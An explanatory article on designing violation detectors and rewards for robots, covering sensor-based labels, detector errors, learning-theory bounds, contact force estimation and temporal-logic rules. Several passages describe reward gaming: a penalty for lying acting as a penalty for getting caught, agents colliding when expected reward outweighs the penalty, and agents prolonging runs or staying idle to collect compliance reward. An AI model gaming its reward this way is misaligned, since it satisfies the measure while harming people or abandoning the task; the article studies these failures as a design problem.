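# From robot sensor readings to a "violation" label: why the reward function is hard to write

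## What is a violation label?

A violation label records whether a robot has broken a rule, with 1 for "broken" and 0 for "not broken". A computer program computes the label from the robot's sensor data. Engineers need such labels when they train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries things out and a program scores the results. To deduct points for an injury, the scoring program must first detect that an injury has happened, using only the sensor data.

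Consider a kitchen robot that chops, stirs and carries pans while people walk about the room. It has several cameras, force sensors in its joints, a touch sensor in its gripper and a thermal camera. Its designer wants it to obey one rule: do not injure a person.

At any moment the kitchen is in some *state*, which includes where the cook's hand is, how hot the pan handle is and whether the cook has just burnt a finger. The robot has no direct access to the state. Each of its sensors gives a *reading*, and all the readings at one moment make up an *observation*. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), a system for training robot arms to do assembly work, makes the same distinction. Its robot acts on two wrist-camera images and the position and velocity of the arm, and never receives the full state. A robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The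 *reward function* gives each step of the robot's behaviour a number, and training adjusts the policy until the sum of those numbers is as large as the training method can make it.

A *violation* is an event in the world that breaks the rule the designer has in mind, such as the burn. A *violation detector* is the function, hand-written or learned from examples, that turns the observations so far into a violation label. If V stands for the detector, o₁ to oₜ for the observations up to step t, and λ for the size of the penalty, the kitchen robot's reward is:

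reward at step t = task reward at step t − λ × V(o₁, …, oₜ)

V takes the whole history as input because a single observation is often not enough to tell whether a violation occurred. For example, if an image shows a cook with her hand under the cold tap, she may have been burned by a hot pan the robot passed her a minute earlier, or she may just be rinsing off flour.

The formula has a term for the label but none for the injury itself. Steven Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a negative reward for lying, which seems like a good idea, is the same as a negative reward for getting caught lying, which seems like a bad one. They are the same because the reward function can only respond to lies that somebody or something detects. He adds that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest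 on how to maximise it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Suppose that reaching across the cook's arm for the salt saves time worth 3 points and carries a 1-in-50 chance of a burn, with the penalty λ set to 100. The expected penalty is 2 points, so the better-scoring policy reaches across. If the detector catches only half of such burns, the expected penalty drops to 1 point. Raising λ to 1,000 would change the robot's choice in this case, but it would also subtract 1,000 points for every harmless touch that the detector misclassified as an injury. A policy trained with that penalty may score best by keeping away from people altogether, or by not cooking.

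### From the rule to the label

Turning "do not injure a person" into a working V takes three steps: translating the words into a fact about the world, the fact into sensor readings, and the readings into code or a trained classifier. A mistake at any step produces wrong labels, even if the other steps are done well. For example, a detector that correctly registers every contact above 50 newtons will still miss a scald.

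Turning a rule's words into a fact means deciding what counts as a violation. A blister presumably counts, and a bruise might. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reprints, also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm "through inaction", so the kitchen robot would break that rule by standing idle while a child reaches for a pan. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for safe handling of objects, includes an example of this decision for a much narrower rule. In words, a jar must stay on the table until its lid is shut, because lifting it while open would spill the contents. In formal logic, the jar must stay on its support until it is closed, never fall and always stand upright. The two versions differ slightly, because lifting an empty open jar breaks the formal rule without spilling anything, and a hard knock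 could spill liquid from a jar that never leaves the table or tips over.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) defines a violation, for its own experiments, as any disturbance of a protected object by the robot. This includes touching, shifting, tilting, toppling or spilling the object, either directly or through something else the robot moved. The definition works for a wine bottle, but it would count a handshake as a violation if it were applied to people.

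If the designer settles on "a burn that blisters", the burn must leave some trace in the sensor readings that harmless events do not, and often it won't. Johannsmeier and Narang estimate outside forces from the torques in their robot's joints, and they report that this estimate cannot separate a person's push from contact with the surroundings while the person is guiding the arm by hand. The kitchen robot's joint sensors have a similar problem telling contact with a worktop from contact with a hip. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that learned judges working from images, video or logs cannot detect events outside those records, such as excessive force that no camera shows. An extra sensor sometimes provides the missing information. *TaRL* (2026) learns rewards from touch because rewards learned from images cannot express everything that matters when a robot handles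 objects, and it reports gains in final success of up to 60% on real robots.

The last step is to define the function itself. There are far too many offending combinations of readings to list, so the designer can either write a formula or train a classifier on labelled examples. In two of their three simulated tasks, Tabbara and colleagues use a formula that takes the smallest distance between the robot arm and any protected object, subtracts a fixed margin, and counts a negative result as a violation. They point out that spilling a liquid, destabilising a stack or setting something heavy on something fragile does not naturally reduce to a distance. A classifier can go directly from an image to "safe" or "unsafe", or it can work in stages. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) trains a network to recognise simple safety-relevant facts in an image, then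 combines those facts using hand-written rules, so an engineer can look up which condition produced an "unsafe" label.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A detector can return 0 when the robot has hurt someone, which is a *missed violation* (a false negative), or return 1 when nothing bad has happened, which is a *false alarm* (a false positive). Tabbara and colleagues measured both errors for eleven vision-language models, general-purpose systems that take images and text and answer in text. Each model received a rule about objects to avoid and a picture combining two views of a simulated scene, one of the whole scene and one from the robot's wrist. The model then had to decide whether the robot had broken the rule. Half of the 500 pictures showed a violation. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported rates.

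| Model | Violations caught (of 250) | Missed violations | False alarms (of 250 harmless) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 141 | 109 | 12 | 75.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 214 | 36 | 161 | 60.6% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 4 | 246 | 0 | 50.8% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models but missed more than 40% of violations. RoboBrain2.5-8B answered "no violation" almost every time, which was correct for half the pictures. The same answer would be correct far more often in a real kitchen, because injuries are rare. If 10 pictures in 10,000 showed an injury, a function that always returned 0 would be 99.9% accurate. At Gemini's error rates, a detector would catch five or six of those injuries and raise about 480 false alarms. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a violation detector, and missed violations and false alarms need to be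 reported separately.

Many trained detectors first compute a score and return 1 only when the score passes a *threshold*. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Combining scores involves the same tradeoff. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses two scores, one for how unfamiliar the observations are and one for how uncertain the policy's next actions are. Requiring both to pass their thresholds cut false alarms sharply and still predicted 91% of failures. Requiring only one to pass caught more failures and caught them sooner, and the paper suggests this setting where a failure could endanger people.

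### Penalty, constraint or trigger

The formula above uses the label as a penalty during training. If a violation goes unlabelled, the robot receives no penalty for it, so training may strengthen the behaviour that caused it.

A designer can instead take the label out of the reward and use it as a constraint. *Safety Modulation* (2025) describes the usual form, a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a reward and a separate cost, which is 1 when a safety violation occurs. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose total cost stays within a limit d. Extra task points cannot make up for exceeding the limit. However, a d above zero still permits some violations, and because the kitchen robot's cost comes from a detector in practice, a policy can stay within the limit while hurting people in ways the detector misses. Constraints also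 vary in strictness. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) calls methods "hard" only if they keep a system strictly inside a safe set of states, which requires an accurate model of the system. It classes Lagrangian methods, a common way of solving constrained problems, as soft because they turn the constraint back into a penalty with an adjustable weight.

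When the label is used as a trigger, a 1 stops the arm or hands control to a safer routine while the robot is working. Detecting a burn after it happens is too late, so run-time systems try to predict violations. Tabbara and colleagues built a filter that estimates, for each action the policy proposes, how close the robot would come to a violation if it took that action and then acted as safely as possible. When the estimate falls below a margin, the filter substitutes another action. In a simulated task of moving a block past objects, a filter working from camera images cut the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the share in which the robot finished the task fell from 100% to 40%. The filter had these results even though it was trained on nearly ideal labels. The researchers judged vision-language models too unreliable to supply the labels, so they computed them from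 the simulator's exact object positions, which are not available in a real kitchen.

False alarms matter a lot in a trigger because each one stops useful work. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets its threshold so that only a small fixed share of successful runs would set off the alarm, and requires several consecutive frames above it so that one noisy frame cannot stop the robot. Such thresholds are sensitive to where the successful runs came from. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), most of the detection methods got worse when real robots started from unfamiliar positions, and some marked most runs as failures.

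A designer can use the label in more than one way. The review of safe reinforcement learning recommends soft penalties in training and a hard filter in operation.

### How engineers label success

Trained reward classifiers are already routine in robot learning, though mostly for judging something other than violations. PAKT has one for each of four jobs: fitting a peg into a hole, a memory module into a motherboard, a fixture into a tray, and a busbar (a metal bar that carries current) into the same tray. Each classifier takes the current wrist-camera images and returns a score between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

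To collect the examples, an operator steered the arm through short runs and held down a button whenever the part was properly in place. Frames recorded with the button down became positive examples (about 1,500 per task), and all others became negative examples (about 3,000 per task). Johannsmeier and Narang deliberately included near misses, such as a half-inserted module or one touching the wrong slot, because a classifier that labeled these as successes would reward the robot for failing. They then froze the classifiers and trained the policies, which completed 98% to 100% of runs in the final tests.

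The method comes from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The paper typically used 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, gathered in around five minutes, and its classifiers were over 95% accurate. *WoVR+* (2026) uses much the same method with three camera images and no history.

All of these classifiers label success, which is usually easier to define than violation. The designer of an assembly task picks a single end state and knows where to point the camera. Once a memory module is in its slot, it stays there, so one frame is enough. A violation such as an injury can happen anywhere around the robot and at any point in a run, by crushing, cutting, burning or tripping, and it may be over in a tenth of a second or show only the next day. Positive examples are also harder to collect, because an operator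 can seat a module as often as the classifier needs but cannot injure people to get 1,500 positive frames. Success labels can be unreliable too. In *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a fixed success classifier's agreement with human confirmations fell to about 46% on one task after the scene changed.

PAKT's reward has no violation term. Preset limits on speed and acceleration bounded the arm's motion, but PAKT claims no guarantee about the worst-case force. A human operator detected violations by watching the training, and took over whenever the arm did something unsafe.

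## Why not list the violating sensor combinations?

The simplest violation detector would be a list of every combination of readings the robot could receive, because it needs no formula or training. The designer would write 1 beside each combination that means a person has been hurt.

Suppose the kitchen robot has only twenty sensors, each with a yes-or-no reading, such as whether the gripper is touching something or whether a person is within reach. These readings have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A computer could store a label for each in about 131 kilobytes. An engineer who spent ten seconds on each label would need 73 forty-hour weeks, which is tedious but possible. With thirty sensors, the job would take about 1,400 years at the same pace.

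Real robots also have cameras. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each number has 256 possible levels, so there are 256^921,600 possible images, a number with about 2.2 million digits. Most of those images look like static and would never occur in a kitchen. But moving a pan by a centimetre or switching on a lamp changes thousands of the values, so there are still far too many images that do occur to list them all.

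A detector is one way of labeling every combination in the list 0 or 1. Even the robot with twenty yes/no sensors has 1,048,576 combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible detectors, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

### Rules that need a history

For some rules, even a complete list of single observations would not work. Suppose the designer counts food poisoning as an injury, and the robot is slicing lettuce. The salad's safety depends on whether the robot cut raw chicken with the same knife twenty minutes ago and has washed the knife since. The list would therefore need an entry for every history of observations. At one observation per second, the twenty yes/no sensors have 2^24,000 possible histories over twenty minutes, a number with more than 7,000 digits.

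*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) puts safety labels on whole sequences of states and actions for a similar reason: the description of the current state often lacks the detail needed to express a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) also labels sequences, and counts a sequence as unsafe if any stretch of it is unsafe.

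Legal rules often depend on history too. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2021) sorts laws by the input a function would need to decide whether an agent had broken them. For a speed limit, the function needs only the current state. Dangerous driving is a pattern of conduct, so the function needs a sequence of actions. Some laws forbid causing a state, such as a person's death, but not the state itself. For attempted crimes, the function also needs the agent's policy, since the forbidden result may never happen.

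Ashton mentions the shortcut of adding a variable to the state that records whether a forbidden sequence has occurred. In the kitchen, a single yes/no value for "this knife has touched raw meat since its last wash" could replace twenty minutes of history. But the designer has to know in advance which facts to record, and many such rules would make the state large again.

### What labelled examples leave open

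Since nobody can label every entry, the designer might label some and have a program work out the rest. Consider a robot with three yes/no sensors, which detect whether it is holding something hot, whether that object is touching anything, and whether a person is within reach. Engineers can safely stage seven of the eight possible combinations, and they label all seven 0. They do not stage the eighth, in which all three answers are yes. The designer can't use these labels to choose between a detector that reports a violation only for the eighth combination and one that never reports a violation, because both fit all seven labels.

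The same thing happens with any number of sensors. With n yes/no sensors and k different combinations labelled, 2^n − k combinations remain, and each could be 0 or 1, so 2^(2^n − k) detectors still fit the labels. For any unlabelled combination, we can pair each of these detectors with the one that differs from it only on that combination. Exactly one detector in each pair classifies the combination as a violation, so exactly half of all the fitting detectors do. If an engineer labelled a million of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 sensors, 2^48,576 detectors would still fit, and they would split evenly on each remaining combination.

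*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives this argument for any number of possible labels. The argument is one of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no learning method works well on every problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version from 1996, which shows that every learning method is right about unseen cases 50% of the time when averaged over all possible yes/no rules.

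In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a version that does not depend on an average. For any learning method and any training set smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which the method has at least a 1 in 7 chance of producing a classifier that is wrong on at least an eighth of cases. A perfect rule for that task exists, and another method would find it. For the twenty yes/no sensors, this result holds for training sets of up to 524,287 examples.

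Robotics researchers face the same counting problem when they try to learn forbidden areas from safe behaviour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) includes an example with 25 cells. Any of them might be unsafe, so there are 2^25 (about 33.6 million) possible unsafe sets. A safe path through ten cells shows that those ten are safe, but the other fifteen still allow 2^15 (32,768) possible unsafe sets.

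The success of similar detectors in other kitchens is evidence that this one will work only if the engineer assumes that kitchens resemble each other. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the count also applies across kitchens. If each kitchen has its own correct rule, then without such an assumption, knowing the rules for the first hundred kitchens leaves every possible rule open for the next. The engineer has to bring some assumption about structure from outside the data.

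### How many examples would be enough?

One way to make such an assumption is to restrict the detector to a limited class of candidate rules, written H, before training. If H is finite, learning theory gives a number of labelled examples, m, that is enough:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

Here |H| is the number of rules in the class, e is the error rate the designer will tolerate, and d is the tolerated chance that an unlucky set of examples leads to a rule with an error rate above e.

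Smith (2017) derives the formula in the lecture slides *Machine Learning (CSE 446)*. A rule is "bad" if it mislabels more than a fraction e of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − e, so it gets all m right with probability at most (1 − e)^m, which is no more than exp(−em). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits every example is at most |H| × exp(−em). Requiring this to be at most d and solving for m gives the bound.

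The table applies the bound to the robot with twenty yes/no sensors, with e = 0.01 and d = 0.05. An "AND" rule reports a violation when certain sensors have certain readings, such as "touching something, and hot, and not holding a lid". A rule can require each sensor to read yes, require it to read no, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 such rules. A decision tree checks one sensor at a time, and each reading determines which sensor it checks next.

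| Rules allowed | Size of the class | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| AND rules | about 3.5 billion | about 2,500 |
| Decision trees, 5 questions deep | about 2^166 | about 11,800 |
| Decision trees, 10 questions deep | about 2^5,445 | about 378,000 |
| Every possible rule | 2^1,048,576 | about 73 million |

The bound grows with the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 69 examples. This is why 2,500 examples are enough to choose among 3.5 billion AND rules. If the designer allows every possible rule, the bound is far larger than the number of combinations, and it would be quicker to label the whole list. (The bound gives a sufficient number, which may be larger than the smallest number that would work.)

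The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is in the class and the labels contain no mistakes. The first condition rules out AND rules for the kitchen robot, because hot contact *or* sharp contact can hurt a person, and no single AND rule covers both. If the correct rule is missing, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David guarantee only that, with enough examples, the learned rule will be nearly as good as the best one in the class, which may still be poor. Such guarantees are relative to the class the designer chose, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, so they do not justify the choice.

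The training examples must also be independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the detector will be used on. A new kitchen or a new cook can break this assumption. Because e counts all errors together, it is as poor a measure as accuracy when injuries are rare.

### Why learning often works anyway

In practice, classifiers often learn from far fewer examples than these counts. Luo and colleagues, for example, trained their success classifiers on about 1,200 images. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 64 bits, can represent up to 2^64,000,000 rules, and the bound for a class of that size is about 4.4 billion examples.

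Goldblum and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that no-free-lunch theorems give equal weight to every possible rule, and almost all of those rules are random. They measure a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Fewer than one in 500,000 of the possible lists of labels for twenty yes/no sensors has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the list itself. Real rules tend to have much shorter programs, and neural networks tend to find simple rules. When the researchers rearranged tables of data on advert clicks and airline delays into pictures, networks designed for photographs still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones.

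They also use a bound that depends on the complexity of the learned rule, K, instead of the number of rules in the class:

true error ≤ training error + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m)

With d = 0.05, if a rule with a 100-bit program fits about 14,500 examples perfectly, its true error is at most 5%. A rule with a 10,000-bit program would need to fit about 1.4 million examples for the same guarantee. The class of rules can be as large as the designer likes, provided that a short rule fits the examples.

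The counting argument therefore proves that learning needs an assumption. A preference for short rules often works, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls it "a special and substantive assumption about what models are good", and notes that it includes the choice of language in which to measure length. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but a cubic formula fits the same three points and turns 0 into 9. Each formula belongs to a class of 361 functions, so class size gives no reason to prefer the obvious one.

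Choosing the simplest rule that fits the examples can produce the wrong violation detector. In the three-sensor kitchen, "never report a violation" and "report a violation when a hot object is touching something and a person is within reach" both fit the seven harmless examples, and the first is shorter. A designer would choose the longer rule because they know that hot objects burn people, a fact that isn't in the examples.

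### What a designer assumes by choosing features

Designers often put this kind of knowledge into a detector by choosing its *features*, which are quantities computed from the raw readings, such as the distance from the gripper to the nearest hand. Many methods for learning rewards do the same. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) computes a robot's reward as a weighted sum of features and learns the weights from people. The features may be hand-made, learned or suggested by a language model, but the method assumes that candidate features already exist. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that choosing a finite set of features limits which reward functions the robot can learn.

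Training data may not show whether the features are right. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on one full cycle of a sine wave. One received the position x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had a training error of 0.3%. On the next cycle, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. The second did well because its features repeat every cycle, as the sine wave does. Its error was 99.8% when measured against a polynomial that nearly matches the sine wave over the first cycle but does not repeat.

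People can sometimes show a robot that a feature is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when the robot's features cannot explain a person's correction, the person guides its arm from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is absent. The robot learns the feature from the raw state and adds it to its reward. This worked on a physical arm with seven joints, but the raw state must contain the relevant information.

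If a detector's features leave out a sensor, the detector must give the same label to any two observations that differ only in that sensor's reading. Suppose the designer leaves out the thermal camera, and the robot hands over 1,000 pans that give identical readings on its other sensors. Fifty have handles hot enough to burn. A detector that labels these handovers 0 misses all fifty burns, and one that labels them 1 raises 950 false alarms. Leaving out the camera does slightly reduce the number of training examples needed, since the bound for AND rules falls by about 110 examples with nineteen yes/no sensors instead of twenty. But no amount of training data would let the detector tell the hot handles from the cold ones.

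## Why do hand-written sensor rules miss cases?

A designer who knows that hot objects burn people can write that knowledge into a rule instead of training a program to learn it from examples. The simplest rule for the kitchen robot is that any contact force above a fixed limit is a violation. The rule is easy to understand, and the designer has to choose only one number. But it misses cases, partly because robot arms estimate contact forces imperfectly and partly because force is a poor guide to injury.

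### How an arm detects contact

In *Robot Collisions*, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) consider it more practical to detect contact with the sensors already in a robot arm's joints than to cover the arm in touch-sensitive skin. One method they survey, the *momentum observer*, compares the arm's expected momentum with its actual momentum.

Suppose an arm with a single joint swings horizontally, and its motor applies a torque (a turning force) of 10 newton-metres for a tenth of a second. Without friction or contact, the arm's angular momentum should rise by 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit. If the rise calculated from the joint's speed is only 0.6 units, something else must have applied an average torque of 4 newton-metres in the opposite direction.

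An arm with several joints does the same calculation for each joint:

r = K × (p − p̂)

Here p is the arm's momentum, computed from its joint speeds and a model of its mass. The predicted momentum, p̂, comes from the same model, the motor torques and gravity. K is a gain that the engineer chooses. The computer also feeds r back into the prediction, so r moves towards the outside torque and settles there:

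rate of change of r = K × (outside torque − r)

If nothing touches the arm, r should stay near zero. The robot in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) registers a collision when r passes a threshold.

The torque estimate lags behind the contact. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (Chen, Pan and Toker, 2026) uses a gain of 10 per second, at which a steady 20-millisecond push registers at only 18% of its true torque. A higher gain makes the estimate respond faster but also amplifies noise. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between detection and robustness, which in extreme cases produces false alarms.

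Errors in the model also look like contact. Chen and colleagues moved a seven-joint arm in a circle with nothing touching it. The observer performed well in simulation, but on the real arm the estimated force varied with posture because of friction and other effects missing from the model. They corrected the estimate with a small neural network trained to match a force sensor's readings, so part of their contact detector is a learned function.

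Turning a torque into a force requires knowing where the contact was. In the single-joint example, a torque of 4 newton-metres could come from 8 newtons applied half a metre from the joint or 16 newtons a quarter of a metre from it. A push aimed straight at the joint's axis produces no torque at all. More joints help, because a contact affects only the joints between it and the base. *Multi-layered Safety of Redundant Robot Manipulators via Task-oriented Planning and Control* (2024) uses this pattern to identify which link of the arm was hit. But even in two dimensions, a contact has three unknowns (two components of force and a position), and an arm with two joints measures only two torques. *Contact Sensing* adds a force sensor at the robot's base to supply the missing measurement.

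### Where the force limits come from

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people. Its pressure limits are based on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. For each point, the specification uses the 75th percentile of these values, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. The separate force limits for a sustained squeeze are 140 newtons on the hands and fingers and 65 newtons on the face. A brief impact on the hand may reach twice the sustained limit. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, incorporated this material.

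These numbers show only when blunt pressure starts to hurt a healthy adult, so they do not cover a child's hand or a frail person's wrist. Force limits are also a poor guide for sharp objects. If a robot presses on a palm with 20 newtons spread over ten square centimetres, the pressure is 2 newtons per square centimetre. If the same force goes through a hundredth of a square centimetre of knife edge, the pressure is 2,000 newtons per square centimetre.

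Even with a perfect force sensor, the rule would mislabel many events. Suppose the kitchen robot closes its gripper on the cook's hand with 150 newtons of force. The robot may be shaking her hand too hard, pulling it away from a falling pot, or crushing it. A rule with a limit of 140 newtons gives all three events the label 1.

Haddadin and colleagues divide collision handling into seven phases. Detecting a collision, locating it and estimating its force do not depend on context. Classifying it as accidental or intentional, or as light or severe, requires extra information about the person, the surroundings and the task, and so does choosing the right reaction. Stopping is the simplest reaction, but a stopped arm can block a person or hold them in place. Continuing to move can be worse, as when a Cruise driverless car misclassified a collision in 2023 and dragged a pedestrian while pulling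 over.

### From a traffic law to a formula

Traffic rules take more account of context than a force limit does, and researchers often write them in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false logic. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article in which researchers explain their own work, gives this rule as an example: if pedestrians are present at a crossing, nearby vehicles must stop. A first translation is:

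always (pedestrian at crossing AND car nearby → car stopped)

The arrow means "if … then". This formula requires the car to be stationary the instant the pedestrian appears, which is impossible. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about two seconds and 14 metres to stop.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, separate obligations by their timing. A *punctual* obligation applies at once, an *achievement* obligation must be met at least once before a deadline, and a *maintenance* obligation must be kept up until a deadline. The crossing rule needs an achievement part and a maintenance part:

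always (pedestrian at crossing AND car nearby → car stays off the crossing until it has stopped)

always (pedestrian at crossing AND car stopped → car stays stopped until the crossing is clear)

The word "until" also causes a problem, because in standard temporal logic "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens. If a recording ended while someone was still crossing, the second formula would be false and the waiting car would count as a violator. Neufeld and colleagues use a related operator, "release", which does not require B to happen.

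The formulas are built from *predicates*, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. The car's perception system has to supply their values. For each predicate, the table gives one possible way to compute it and a case that the rule's wording leaves open.

| Predicate | What the car might compute | Unsettled case |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at crossing | A detected person within 1 metre of the kerb | Someone chatting to a friend beside the crossing |
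| Car nearby | Less than 30 metres to the stop line | A car queuing behind a lorry that has already stopped |
| Car stopped | Speed below 0.1 metres per second | A car creeping forward as the pedestrian passes |
| Crossing clear | No detected person on the car's side of the road | Someone who turns back for a dropped bag |

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed such cases in 1958, using a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by debatable cases, and he later called this *open texture*. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose can matter even in core cases. A working military truck mounted on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial is certainly a vehicle, but the rule was probably not meant to keep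 it out.

A violation detector has to return 0 or 1 for every input from the first day, so whoever writes "within 1 metre of the kerb" decides thousands of debatable cases in advance, perhaps without noticing any of them. A court applying a rule against vehicles in a park can wait until someone rides a bicycle there, then hear arguments about what the rule is for before deciding whether a bicycle counts.

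Some vague phrases do translate well into physics. German traffic law requires drivers, as a rule, to keep far enough back that they could stop behind the car in front even if it braked suddenly. If v is the driver's speed, t the reaction time, b the driver's braking rate, and u and a the speed and braking rate of the car in front, "far enough" becomes:

distance ≥ v × t + v²/2b − u²/2a

With both cars at 100 km/h, a reaction time of half a second, and braking rates of 8 metres per second squared for the driver's car and 10 for the car in front, the safe distance is about 24 metres. If the driver's car can brake at only 6, it is about 40 metres. The formula is exact, but the braking rate b depends on the tyres, the load and the road surface, which the car has to estimate. The same law forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a "compelling reason", and there is no such formula for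 deciding what counts as one.

Designers can also give a predicate a name that overstates what its code detects. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post from a rescue-robotics centre, describes a researcher who told the press that his robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it avoided people. The robot was avoiding heat sources, which include people. Its "person" predicate would also be true of a hot oven.

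### Paying for nothing

A formula with correct predicates can still make a bad reward. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the crossing rule holds on every empty road. A car that earns a point for each moment the rule holds can collect points by driving where there are no pedestrians.

Neufeld and colleagues observed this behaviour with a method called the *restraining bolt*, which gives a reinforcement-learning agent extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a temporal formula. The agents prolonged their runs to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles.

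They then worked through a small example to show that changing the size of the reward may not help. A simulated merchant earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it delivers to market. The rule is that if the merchant is at a tree, it must not take wood. The designer pays r points for each step at which the rule holds, and each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 10%. The merchant starts in a square where bandits attack, and three of its options matter:

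- It can fight its way out, gather ore, leave the wood alone and deliver the ore, collecting r on ten steps.
- It can follow the same route but also take the wood. It loses r once and gains 150 points for gathering and delivering the wood.
- It can stay where it is and keep failing to escape. It collects r on fifteen steps, because there is no tree there, and then loses 50 points.

The value of r must be above 103.1 for leaving the wood to score better than taking it, but below 60.0 for delivering the ore to score better than staying put. No value meets both conditions, so the merchant either breaks the rule or stays put instead of delivering the ore.

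Their solution is to give no reward for compliance and deduct points for violations. The opposite of "always (if A then B)" is "eventually (A and not B)", and the agent loses points each time the second formula becomes true. In the merchant's case, staying put now earns nothing, and by the same arithmetic, any penalty above 103.1 makes the compliant route the best of the three.

Penalties also work for *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which are rules about what to do once another rule has been broken. In Robohub's example, a driver must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes too close, the driver must slow down to leave more room in front. A single formula that joins both rules with "and" is false as soon as the first rule is broken, so an agent gains nothing by obeying the second. Neufeld and colleagues gave each rule its own penalty. Their merchant lost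 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender its goods if attacked there. It surrendered its goods in one dangerous area that it had to cross, then went around a second.

The designers found these penalties by trial and error, and the agent has to retrain when the rules change. A later version, described in the Robohub article, ranks the rules and calculates how large each penalty must be. Its designers prove that if the agent finds the optimal policy, it will break the rules as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked ones. Their experiments took place in a grid world.

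Both versions also take the predicates as given. In the 2024 paper, a labelling function lists the predicates that are true in each state, such as "at danger" or "sundown", and in the simulator these labels are always correct. The kitchen robot would have to work out from its sensor readings whether "the cook is hurt" is true, and the penalty method does not help with that.

### Harm compared with what?

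Suppose the robot grips the cook's wrist hard enough to bruise it. This helped her if the robot was pulling her away from a falling pot and harmed her if there was no pot, but the force readings could be identical. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the robot had not gripped her, which no sensor can record.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to express harm in a form that a planning program could use. Its constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids the program to make a condition C false if C was true at the start, even if the user orders it to. A weaker constraint, restore(C), lets the program make C false temporarily if C is true again at the end, and the user's orders override this constraint. A kitchen robot might treat "the cook is uninjured" as a dont-disturb condition and "the worktop is clean"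 as a restore condition.

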